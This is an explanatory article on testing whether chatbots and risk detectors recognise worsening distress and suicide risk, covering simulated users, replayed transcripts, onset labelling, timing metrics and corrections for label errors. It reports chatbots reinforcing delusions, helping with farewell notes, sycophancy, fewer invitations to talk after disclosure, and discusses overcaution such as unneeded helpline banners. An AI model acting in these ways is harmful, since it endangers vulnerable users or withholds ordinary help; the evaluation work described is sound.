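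An AI judge scored each turn on 13 mental-health risks. It found concerning behaviour with nearly every profile and in most of the chatbots, with the lowest average in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the highest in Grok 4. These scores measure the quality of the chatbots' replies, not whether the chatbots recognised the user's condition. They also don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour, because the simulated user keeps steering the conversation towards its assigned aim.

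After peer review, the researchers added an experiment, which is described in the journal's *Peer Review File*. They took just over 500 conversations in which the chatbot had written a seriously concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, and some of the improvement lasted for five turns. The simulated user, however, pushed only slightly less hard. The researchers note that its reaction is hard to interpret because it had been instructed to keep pressing. A real person might have calmed down or closed the app. Simulated users like this one are good for finding failures, but they can't show whether a better reply would have helped a real person.

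The reviewers had also objected that a single human expert was too little validation. The team recruited 27 clinicians, who gave 491 ratings without knowing the profile, the chatbot or the AI judge's score. They rated the simulated users' realism at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 2.89 for communication style in VERA-MH. The teams asked different questions, but the amount of text probably also affected the ratings. SIM-VAIL's clinicians rated single exchanges, while VERA-MH's read whole conversations, where repetition is much easier to notice.

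The AI judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with the clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.41 between clinicians who rated the same item. Weilnhammer and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge performs about as well as human reliability allows. That is fair, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the clinicians' ratings, so neither the judge nor a single clinician makes a good reference. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.9 with each other, far more closely than with clinicians, so they may make the same mistakes. One reviewer observed that Claude seemed to rate its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did.

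### Transluce and distress hidden in a task

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that AI judges scored.

Transluce also had information about real users that most researchers lack. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users resemble real ones.

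Like OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations, this test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often real people encounter a failure. The 50,000 conversations simulate only 157 users, with about four conversations per user for each model, and Transluce designed many of those users as difficult edge cases.

Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these tests. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining failures tended to occur when the user asked for help with a task. Models wrote fiction about suicide even when details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at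 detecting" distress of this kind.

Joel's fifth message is a request of this sort, and his chatbot complied by writing the page about the dog. A set of simulated users should therefore include some whose distress shows only in what they ask for. But compliance alone doesn't prove that the chatbot missed the danger. Axios notes that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, for example when a model urges the user to seek support and then supplies the requested text.

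Most outside researchers test models through the developer interface (API) instead of the consumer app. Transluce had special access to compare the two and found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners with crisis resources. This supports grading replies through the API. But if a separate classifier triggers the banner, an API test may leave out the detector that the company relies on.

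### Attempts at more realistic users

Simulated patients are often easier to console than people. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulated depressed patients with human conversations and finds that the simulated patients varied too little, resolved their emotions too quickly and tended to follow the same path from negative to positive. A simulated user who cheers up quickly makes a chatbot look effective and gives a detector few warning signs late in the conversation. The human conversations are also an imperfect standard, because some were acted or written by crowd workers.

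In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by modelling how a person's thoughts and feelings affect one another. One language model, the Observer, turns a profile into a network of these effects. For instance, anxiety might lead someone to avoid talking about their troubles, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse. A second model, the Actor, plays the person. Between 1% and 16% of the links in its network start out hidden, and the conversation can reveal them. The Observer then reconstructs the network from the transcript, and training favours conversations in which the reconstruction resembles the original.

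This automates part of what the clinicians did for VERA-MH by checking whether a transcript shows what the profile contains. It could also encourage oversharing, because a profile is easiest to reconstruct when the patient explains everything.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and, on average, rated SimAI higher for authenticity and realistic help-seeking than the other simulators in the comparison. Its patients also varied more in their behavior when given the same short profile. They followed the profile slightly less closely, scoring 0.94 out of 1 for alignment, against 0.99 and 0.97 for two older simulators. This difference matters little for training clinicians, but when testing a detector, a departure from the profile can make the label wrong. The alignment score also has no separate item for suicide risk.

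Other researchers start from real language. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes simulated users built from individual people's Reddit posts, and a check on whether each one reproduced that person's style or just wrote generically. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, made a user simulator more realistic through repeated competition with a second model, the discriminator. They argue that a good simulator must also expose the failures of the system it tests. Realistic style helps with that, but it doesn't guarantee that a simulated user meant to be guarded will stay guarded.

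### Replaying real conversations

Replay avoids the problem of invented language by using messages that people actually typed. The cost is that the user can no longer react.

| Method | Who writes the user's messages | Can the user react? | What the developer knows about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | A language model | Yes | The profile, if the model follows it |
| Fixed script | A researcher or clinician | No | What the writer intended |
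| Replay | A real person | No | Often only the transcript |

Suppose a developer replays Joel's conversation to a new chatbot, which asks about suicide after his fourth message. His fifth message will still be the request about the dog, because that is what he typed to the old chatbot, so the developer can't learn whether asking early would have helped. A fixed script has the same drawback, but it lets researchers compare many models on identical messages. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), for example, reports on 15 models that each received the same 30-message conversation, in which a user gradually slips into psychosis.

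In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbots had caused them psychological harm, such as delusional thinking. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long. At each user message, the model under test received the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. An AI judge scored the reply, and the researchers then discarded it and continued with the original transcript. The judge looked for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion and discouraging self-harm. In earlier work, its labels had agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time.

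Adding 350 earlier messages to the replayed history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1% when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Tests that use short excerpts may therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for people who have been talking to it for weeks.

DelusionEval also shows that using the original replies as a baseline can overstate a new model's improvement. The original chatbots' replies showed delusion-related behaviour in 86.2% of the sampled turns, and GPT-5.4 showed it in 15.6%, an apparent improvement of 70.6 percentage points. But GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed it in only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. About half of the apparent improvement would have appeared without changing the model.

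This happened at least partly because the researchers had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. A chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next, so replaying its worst moments will usually produce better replies. Moore and colleagues add that the original products may have used system prompts or memories of past chats that the replay lacks, in which case the test underestimates the bad behaviour in real use. To find out whether a new model is better than the old one, a developer should replay both under the same conditions.

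Most of these difficulties disappear for a classifier that only reads messages, because it doesn't need the user to react. The developer can run it over the real transcript and compare its flags with clinicians' labels. But the person's state remains unknown. Moore and colleagues at least had participants who reported being harmed, but such a report doesn't establish at which message a crisis began.

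### Three kinds of test at Anthropic

Anthropic has published results for single messages, longer test conversations and real conversations that Claude had to continue. The real conversations involved mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm, and users had shared them through the app's feedback button. An older Claude model had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing course is harder.

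The percentages show how often each model responded appropriately. The single-message column covers only requests with clear risk.

| Model | Single messages | Conversations with several turns | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

All three models date from 2025, so the table is more useful for comparing the tests than for judging Claude today. The highest and lowest scores differ by only 1.5 percentage points on the single-message test, but by 30 points in the longer conversations and 55 in the continued ones. A developer that ran only the single-message test would have scored Opus 4.1 at 97% and not learned that it responded inappropriately in 44% of the longer scenarios.

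Opus 4.5 did better in the continued conversations than in the ordinary longer ones, although Anthropic calls the continued conversations the harder test. The two tests use different conversations, so the difference between a model's scores is hard to interpret. Anthropic stresses that the continued conversations measure recovery from an older model's mistakes. They don't show how likely Claude is to respond well from the start. They also come from people who pressed a feedback button, who may not be typical users.

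The choice of conversations matters just as much in Anthropic's similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That test used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those in which Claude had responded badly. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10% of them. Anthropic sees considerable room for improvement, but readers can't tell how bad that result is without knowing how many of the conversations needed correcting.

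Anthropic also checked for overcaution and found that the models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests about topics such as suicide-prevention research. This low refusal rate doesn't measure false alarms, because Claude could answer a student's question about suicide statistics in full and still add a helpline number after wrongly concluding that the student was at risk.

### A checklist for simulated tests

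- Have clinicians read each transcript without seeing the profile, and record how much risk and openness they find. They should read the whole conversation, and nobody who wrote the profiles should take part. Publish how often their ratings match the profiles, and break down the detector's results by what the clinicians saw.
- Use more than one model to play the users and more than one to judge the transcripts, preferably from different families than the chatbot under test. If the judge changes between two versions of a chatbot, grade the old transcripts again with the new judge. Otherwise a stricter judge can look like a worse chatbot.
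- Compare the simulated messages with real ones for length, repetition, how early users mention distress and how often they leave without warning. Developers can do this with pooled statistics from their own traffic. Others can start with MHUsage, a dataset that Transluce released to describe how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.
- Include enough harmless profiles to measure false alarms. VERA-MH has ten users without any risk, and Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each. A detector that raised no false alarms in those 20 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 16%. Some of the harmless profiles should closely resemble the risky ones, such as a second Joel who sleeps badly, wants to drop his Thursday shifts and needs someone to look after the dog because he is going on holiday.

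## Measuring whether worsening distress is recognised in time

Suppose a developer runs two detectors on Joel's conversation. One flags his fourth message, in which he says his sister would have an easier year without him. The other flags his seventh, in which he says he has thought about killing himself. If the developer scores each conversation only once, both detectors will count as correct. But by the seventh message the chatbot has already written the page about the dog, and Joel sends only one more message before he closes the app.

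A single label also merges conversations that went wrong in different ways. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes four patterns in simulated chats: almost no rise in the chatbot's concerning behaviour, a gradual rise, an early rise that lasted, and a rise followed by recovery. Slow-building danger may also be harder to recognise. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports on a test by the company Mpathic, which used 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Six leading models handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs, and a co-founder said that the quality of advice tends to fall as conversations get longer. (AI labs pay Mpathic to help with this problem, so it has an interest in finding it.)

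A developer can't tell whether a flag came late without knowing when the danger became visible. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on only the first part of excerpts from Chinese group chats about suicide. The models were poor at recognising suicide attempts until they had seen most of the excerpt, and the researchers conclude that evidence of high risk often comes late. But they had built each excerpt by starting with an alarming message and adding messages from before and after it. The alarming message would often fall near the middle, so a model that saw the first 30% may have had nothing alarming to recognise.

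### Marking the onset of danger

The onset is the earliest turn at which a careful reader would act, knowing only what the user has written so far. To find it, clinicians read the conversation one message at a time. After each message, they choose whether to continue as normal, ask the user about suicide, or treat the user as in crisis. The software locks each answer before showing the next message, so clinicians can't revise it after reading later messages.

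The middle option exists because many early signs justify only a question. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a design in which hopeless or ambiguous statements lead to clarification before any decision to escalate. Joel might therefore have two onsets, one at message four, when a clinician would ask a question, and one at message seven, when his answer settles whether to escalate. Timing should start at the earlier onset for a chatbot that can ask questions and at the later one for a classifier that alerts a human reviewer.

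Clinicians also need rules for what doesn't count. Under the labelling instructions in *LiFT* (2026), written for series of Reddit posts, a change of topic isn't a change of mood, and stronger wording isn't an escalation unless the severity has increased. If Joel had started swearing about his shifts, that alone would not be an onset. Clinicians also need a rule for old disclosures, which *Risk Governance* treats as insufficient on their own to either confirm or dismiss present risk.

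Even with good rules, raters will choose different messages. Suppose three clinicians choose messages four, five and seven for Joel. The median is five, which is also the first message at which two of the three would have acted. Unlike the mean, the median still works if a clinician would never have acted, because the developer can place "never" after the last message. Choices of four, six and never give an onset of six, while four, never and never give no onset.

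The developer should also keep the range of onsets that clinicians mark, because a flag at message seven is three turns late by one clinician's standard and on time by another's. If clinicians typically differ by three turns, a one-turn difference between two detectors means little unless it holds with every clinician's onsets.

### Switches and escalations in mood

The closest thing to a public set of onset labels comes from research on "moments of change". In *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text*, Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues (2022) had three annotators read 500 timelines, totalling 18,702 posts, from the peer-support network TalkLife. The annotators marked sudden shifts between positive and negative mood ("switches") and gradual movements towards a more extreme mood ("escalations").

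The three annotators seldom agreed on where switches and escalations happened. Of the posts that at least one annotator labelled a switch, all three agreed on 8% and at least two agreed on 30%. For escalations, the figures were 19% and 50%. The one native English speaker marked almost twice as many switches as either of the others, mostly by noticing very subtle shifts. A majority vote discards anything that only the most perceptive reader saw, which is a drawback if the aim is to catch danger early.

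Tsakalidis and colleagues also added a measure that counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a set number of posts of the label, because ordinary scoring gives no credit to a model that finds the right change one post too late. This is sensible for studying mood, but it treats late predictions the same as early ones. A crisis test should report early and late predictions separately.

However, the labels do not mark crisis onsets. Getting a job, for example, can count as a switch. For an escalation, the annotators marked the peak, but timing a detector requires the first post of the range. They also saw the whole timeline, so they labelled with hindsight.

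CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, has turned the task into a competition. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (2026) describes the latest version, in which teams again identify switches and escalations and receive timelines from 30 Reddit users for training. The CUNY team set aside ten users' timelines to choose between its models, so one or two unusual users could have determined which one it picked.

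### Delay and the share recognised in time

Once each conversation has an onset, the delay is the number of the flagged turn minus the number of the onset turn. Suppose a developer tests two detectors on five conversations that contain a crisis:

| Conversation | Onset | Detector A flags | Detector B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Second user | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Third user | 6 | 10 | Never |
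| Fourth user | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Fifth user | 5 | 6 | Never |

Detector A finds every crisis, with a median delay of two turns. Detector B has a median delay of zero, but only because the median leaves out the two crises it missed. The share of crises recognised within a set number of turns is harder to misread because it counts a miss as a failure. Within one turn of onset, A recognises 40% and B 60%; within five turns, A recognises 100% and B still 60%.

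The ranking depends on the limit, so the developer should choose the limit before seeing the results, based on how soon users tend to leave. A user who leaves before the limit without being flagged counts as a miss. The developer should count flags before the onset separately, since they may be lucky guesses or responses to signs the clinicians overlooked.

A chatbot that detects crises itself produces no flags whose timing can be measured. The developer can instead use the replay method from Moore and colleagues, which generates a new reply at every user message, and measure the delay up to the first reply that shows recognition. Because replies vary between runs, the developer should repeat the replay and report the share of runs in which the chatbot recognises the danger at each turn.

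### The eRisk competitions and ERDE

Most published work on timing comes from eRisk, a competition held at the European conference CLEF. CLEF's *eRisk* describes the competition's early-detection task, in which a system reads users' Reddit discussions in order. After each one, it can raise an alert that the user is depressed, but it cannot withdraw the alert.

The competition's best-known measure is the early-risk detection error, or ERDE. It assigns each user a penalty and averages the penalties, so lower is better. In the formula, k is the number of items the system has processed when it raises the alert, and o is a deadline the organisers choose, usually 5 or 50 items.

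| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Real case, no alert | 1 |
| Real case, alert after k items | 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)) |
| Not a case, alert | About 0.13 |
| Not a case, no alert | 0 |

The penalty for a false alarm dates from the first competition, whose organisers set it to the share of depressed people in the test set (52 out of 401), according to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019).

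Suppose a system monitors ten users, four of them real cases, with a deadline of five messages. It flags one case after two messages (a penalty of 0.05), one after five (0.50) and one after eight (0.95), and it misses the fourth (1.00). It also raises one false alarm (0.13). The penalties total 2.63, which divided by ten users gives an ERDE of 0.26. The formula penalises an alert after eight messages almost as heavily as a missed case. With a deadline of 50, it gives almost the same penalty to an alert after one message and an alert after 40.

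*Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) lists this sudden rise among ERDE's faults, along with the fact that a perfect system doesn't score exactly zero and that the result is hard to interpret. The eRisk results illustrate the last problem. The test set had 102 depressed users among 909, so a system that never raised an alert would score 102 / 909, or 0.11. With a deadline of 50, several entries that flagged practically everyone after one or two discussions scored 0.10, and the best entries scored 0.03. Dividing these scores by 0.11 makes them easier to interpret, because it shows that the best entries had roughly a quarter of the error of a system that never raised an alert, and that flagging everyone was only slightly better than never raising one.

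The organisers now also report the median delay among correct alerts, and a score that multiplies F1 by a speed factor. The median can also mislead, because it leaves out the users an entry missed. One entry correctly identified about one of the 102 depressed users and still had the best possible median delay. The speed factor is calibrated for long Reddit histories, so a correct alert after eight items loses only 3%, and flagging Joel in his last message would get a nearly perfect speed factor.

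A more basic difference from crisis detection is that eRisk gives each user one label for their whole history, which averages more than four years for depressed users, and counts the delay from the first item. The competition therefore measures how little text a system needs to identify a depressed person, not how quickly it detects that someone is getting worse. A chatbot developer can still use the ERDE formula by counting k from the point where distress begins to worsen and setting a deadline of a few turns.

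eRisk has another task that looks closer to a chatbot conversation. In 2026, systems interviewed 20 personas, each a language model trained to imitate someone with a given level of depression. They had to estimate the persona's score on a standard depression questionnaire without asking about depression directly, and longer interviews counted against them. Gong and Guecha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, whose team came second of 21, found that one persona denied being hard on itself in one session and said it was "definitely harder on myself" in another. Their two interviewers gave a persona with a true score of 6 out of 63 scores of 28 and about 20. The personas' severity is also fixed, so the task tests efficient questioning and contains no worsening to detect.

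### The same message after two different histories

A detector can flag Joel's fifth message for the wrong reason. For example, it might flag any request for instructions "in case someone else has to take over". A developer can test for this by giving the detector the same message twice, once after Joel's first four messages and once after a conversation in which he is planning a holiday and needs a dog-sitter. The detector should flag the message only in the first case.

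Suppose a developer runs 100 such pairs:

| | Flag after harmless history | No flag after harmless history |
|---|---|---|
| Flag after worrying history | 55 | 25 |
| No flag after worrying history | 5 | 15 |

Most of the detector's flags come from the final message alone. It flags 80 of the 100 messages when they follow a worrying history, but it also flags 60 of the same messages when they follow a harmless one. It flags the message after the worrying history and not after the harmless one in only 25 pairs.

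The two histories should have the same length and tone, since a detector may otherwise react to those differences instead of the content. The developer should also vary where the worrying messages appear, placing them just before the final message, 30 turns earlier or in a previous conversation.

Published studies have mostly compared risk ratings made with some user history to ratings made with none. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 5,657 real conversations from 427 users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, each scored with and without what the user had revealed earlier. About a quarter of the conversations that seemed low-risk on their own became high-risk when scored with the user's health history. This is strong evidence that history can change a rating. But without a comparison using harmless histories, it's hard to tell how much of the change came from relevant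 facts and how much from a general tendency to rate people with medical histories as at risk.

The effect was smaller when Wang and colleagues kept only the alarming message. GPT-5's F1 fell from 72.0 to 69.2, and several models improved. The researchers had found these messages by searching for suicide-related terms, so the messages already contained strong hints. A paired test should use final messages that reveal little by themselves.

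### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI published results for cases where earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updates improved "safe-response performance" by 50%. In tests that spread the warning signs across several conversations, where the safety summaries matter, the improvement for GPT-5.5 Instant was 39%. The corresponding improvements for harm to others were 16% in single conversations and 52% across several.

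The post doesn't give the starting rates. If a 50% improvement means that the rate of safe replies rose by half, it could have gone from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In that case, the rate can't have started above 67%, so the earlier version failed at least a third of these deliberately difficult tests. The post also omits the number of test conversations, the number of remaining failures and how many turns the model took to respond safely.

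OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its safety summaries. It reports that everyday replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference between them. But the summaries are intended for rare, high-risk situations, so everyday chats are a weak test. False alarms are most likely to harm people who are wrongly given a summary, such as a novelist whose draft looked like a confession. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could carry one mistake into several later conversations. Paired tests with correct, mistaken and absent summaries would show how often that happens.

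### A model that became less inviting

A model's recognition of risk can improve during a conversation while its response gets worse, or the reverse. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees played five invented clients in chats with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. Each of a client's seven messages introduced one new risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They then recorded whether each of the 829 replies acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific resource and invited further discussion.

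As the clients disclosed more, the odds that the model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% for roughly every two turns. Only 14% of replies overall invited the client to keep talking, and an invitation was 16% as likely on the seventh turn as on the first. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from about 5% to 0.8%. A test that measured only recognition would have shown the model improving throughout and missed the decline in invitations.

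The researchers interpret this as withdrawal in response to disclosure, but every turn added a risk factor, so the design can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of conversation length. The model might issue fewer invitations in any long chat, which the study could have tested with seven-message conversations about something harmless. The study also covers only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, and only one clinician rated each reply. The result is still a good reason to plot recognition and response separately for every turn.

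### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

A detector that checks every message catches danger sooner, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over n messages is 1 − specificityⁿ.

| Specificity per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

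To keep the figure at 1% over 50 turns, a detector would need a specificity of about 99.98% per turn.

In practice, a detector's errors across the turns of a conversation are not independent. A novelist who writes about suicide for 50 turns can mislead the detector in the same way each time, and a detector that rereads the whole conversation at each turn sees the misleading passage again. Earlier turns can also bias an AI judge, so in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) the judge scored each reply without them. That makes sense for grading single replies, but a judge without the history can't recognise danger that builds up.

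A depression detector can repeat the same errors across versions and from round to round. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, built five versions of a detector, and all five falsely flagged the same nine people. These users wrote with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. To prevent false alarms, Chiu required three confident rounds in a row before an alert. Compared with requiring one, this reduced false alarms from 17 to 16 among 159 users without depression and moved the median alert from round five to round six. The rule should have removed far more false alarms if the errors had been independent from round to round. All five versions also missed the same three depressed users, whose estimated probability of depression never rose above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds.

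*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found similar clustering in a detector of risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions. After one detection, the same behaviour was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to be detected in the next reply as its overall rate would predict. Much of this clustering probably occurred because the chatbots really repeated the behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about errors than Chiu's nine users. It does show that turns from one conversation are far from independent tests.

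Detectors with the same specificity per turn can give false alarms to very different numbers of users, depending on how the errors cluster. A detector with 99% specificity per turn will raise about 500 false flags across 1,000 harmless conversations of 50 turns each. If the errors are independent, they will affect about 395 conversations. If they cluster, they could all fall on 20 novelists (2% of conversations), with 25 flags each, and those users would see a helpline banner every other message.

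A developer can't calculate the false-alarm rate per conversation from the rate per turn, because turns in the same conversation aren't independent. It has to run the detector on complete harmless conversations of realistic length and count how many contain at least one flag. The margin of error should also be based on the number of conversations, since 50 turns in one conversation are closer to one test than to 50.

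## Correcting results for errors in labels and AI judges

Developers score detectors against labels, some of which will be wrong. When crises are rare, even a few wrong labels can make a good detector look bad.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations (1%) are crises, and a detector flags exactly those 1,000. The labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so they mark as crises 800 of the real ones and 990 of the other 99,000 conversations.

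| | Labelled crisis | Labelled no crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

The detector is perfect, but its measured sensitivity is only 45% (800 of 1,790) because 990 harmless conversations that it correctly left unflagged count as missed crises. Its measured PPV is 80% (800 of 1,000) because 200 correct flags count as false alarms.

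The effect of label errors depends on the base rate. In a test set with 500 crises among 1,000 conversations, labels with the same error rates would include only five false crises, and the detector's measured sensitivity would be 99%. But its measured specificity would fall to 83%, because the 100 crises missing from the labels would count as false alarms.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated a similar problem with five medical tests. Treating one test as a perfect reference, although it missed about a third of infections, made the specificity of the other four look 10 to 20 percentage points too low. In 1,000 simulated studies, the 95% intervals for that specificity never contained the true value.

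Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes. A detector that copied the labels in the first example would score 100% on both sensitivity and PPV, although the true values are 80% and 45%. A developer comparing its scores with those of the perfect detector would choose the wrong one. A detector could easily share the labels' mistakes if the same language model, or two closely related ones, supplied both the labels and the flags.

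### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A developer that knows how often the labels are wrong can work backwards to the true rate. Positive labels come from crises that the labels catch and from harmless conversations that they mark by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

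true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula uses the sensitivity and specificity of the labels. To correct the perfect detector's score, the developer applies the formula separately to flagged and unflagged conversations. The labels mark 80% of the flagged conversations as crises, which the formula corrects to (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 100%. They mark 1% of the unflagged conversations as crises, which the formula corrects to 0%. The detector's corrected sensitivity and PPV are then both 100%. This works only if the labels are equally accurate for flagged and unflagged conversations.

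The correction is much less reliable when the observed rate is very low. Suppose an AI judge marks 0.15% of conversations as crises, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The true rate is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.056%. Nearly two-thirds of the judge's positives are therefore false. (OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent among weekly users is also 0.15%, but the error rates here are invented, so this is not a correction of that estimate.)

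Tiny changes in specificity greatly change the answer:

| Judge's specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.156% |
| 99.95% | 0.111% |
| 99.90% | 0.056% |
| 99.85% | 0% |
| 99.80% | −0.056%, which is impossible |

Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 70% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 0.056% to 0.072%.

Few developers could measure specificity this precisely. Clinicians would have to label about 96,000 non-crisis conversations to estimate a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.02 percentage points. Even then, the corrected rate could be from about 0.03% to 0.08%.

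*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from an East African survey, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, so the corrected rate is 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate would be 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

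A negative rate can arise by chance in a small sample, or it can mean the assumed error rates are wrong for this population. Replacing it with zero and reporting no crises would hide both possibilities. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the formula often produces negative rates, and they object to treating a test's accuracy as known exactly. A developer should therefore include uncertainty about the label errors in the margin of error, as Edwards and colleagues do.

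### Estimating the truth from several raters

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the labels' error rates, which a developer may not know without perfect labels to compare against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's errors when nobody knows the true answers. The method is an early example of a latent class model, which treats the truth as a hidden category and infers it from the pattern of the raters' answers.

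The calculation goes back and forth between the truth and the errors:

1. Start with a guess at the truth for each conversation, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat that guess as correct and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each conversation is a crisis, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guess, until the numbers stop changing.

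Suppose three raters each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of conversations are crises. Two raters mark a conversation as a crisis and the third does not. The probability that a conversation is a crisis and gets these answers is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.0128. The probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021. The probability that this conversation is a crisis is therefore 0.0128 / (0.0128 + 0.0021), or 86%. If only 1% of conversations were crises, that probability would fall to 35%, and the majority vote would be wrong for most conversations with these answers.

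The method needs at least three raters. Three raters answering yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns, so many different estimates fit equally well. The developer also has to assume that the raters do better than chance, because the calculation could otherwise swap crises and non-crises.

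The key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model is that raters' errors are independent given the truth (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). This means that if a conversation really is a crisis, the chance that one clinician misses it doesn't depend on whether another clinician did.

### When every rater misses the same language

That assumption is implausible for crisis labels. If a clinician misses a crisis, the user probably expressed it indirectly, as Joel did when he wrote that his sister would have an easier year without him. Other clinicians and AI judges are then more likely to miss it too.

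Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, 600 explicit and 400 indirect. Two clinicians and an AI judge each catch 95% of the explicit crises. None of them can tell indirect crises from ordinary conversations, so each marks 1% of each group as crises. The raters' errors are otherwise independent.

| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crises | 1,000 | 600 |
| Sensitivity of each rater | 57% | 95% |

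The model will underestimate the number of crises and greatly overestimate the raters' accuracy. Checking its fit to the data could not reveal the mistake, because 600 crises and 95% sensitivity would produce exactly the same pattern of answers. Adding more conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Raters usually share some of their errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, across 504 combinations of accuracy, base rate, sample size and correlation. Models that assumed the tests' errors were independent typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two related tests by about nine percentage points, and in the worst 2.5% of cases by about 40 points or more. They also underestimated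 how many people had the disease.

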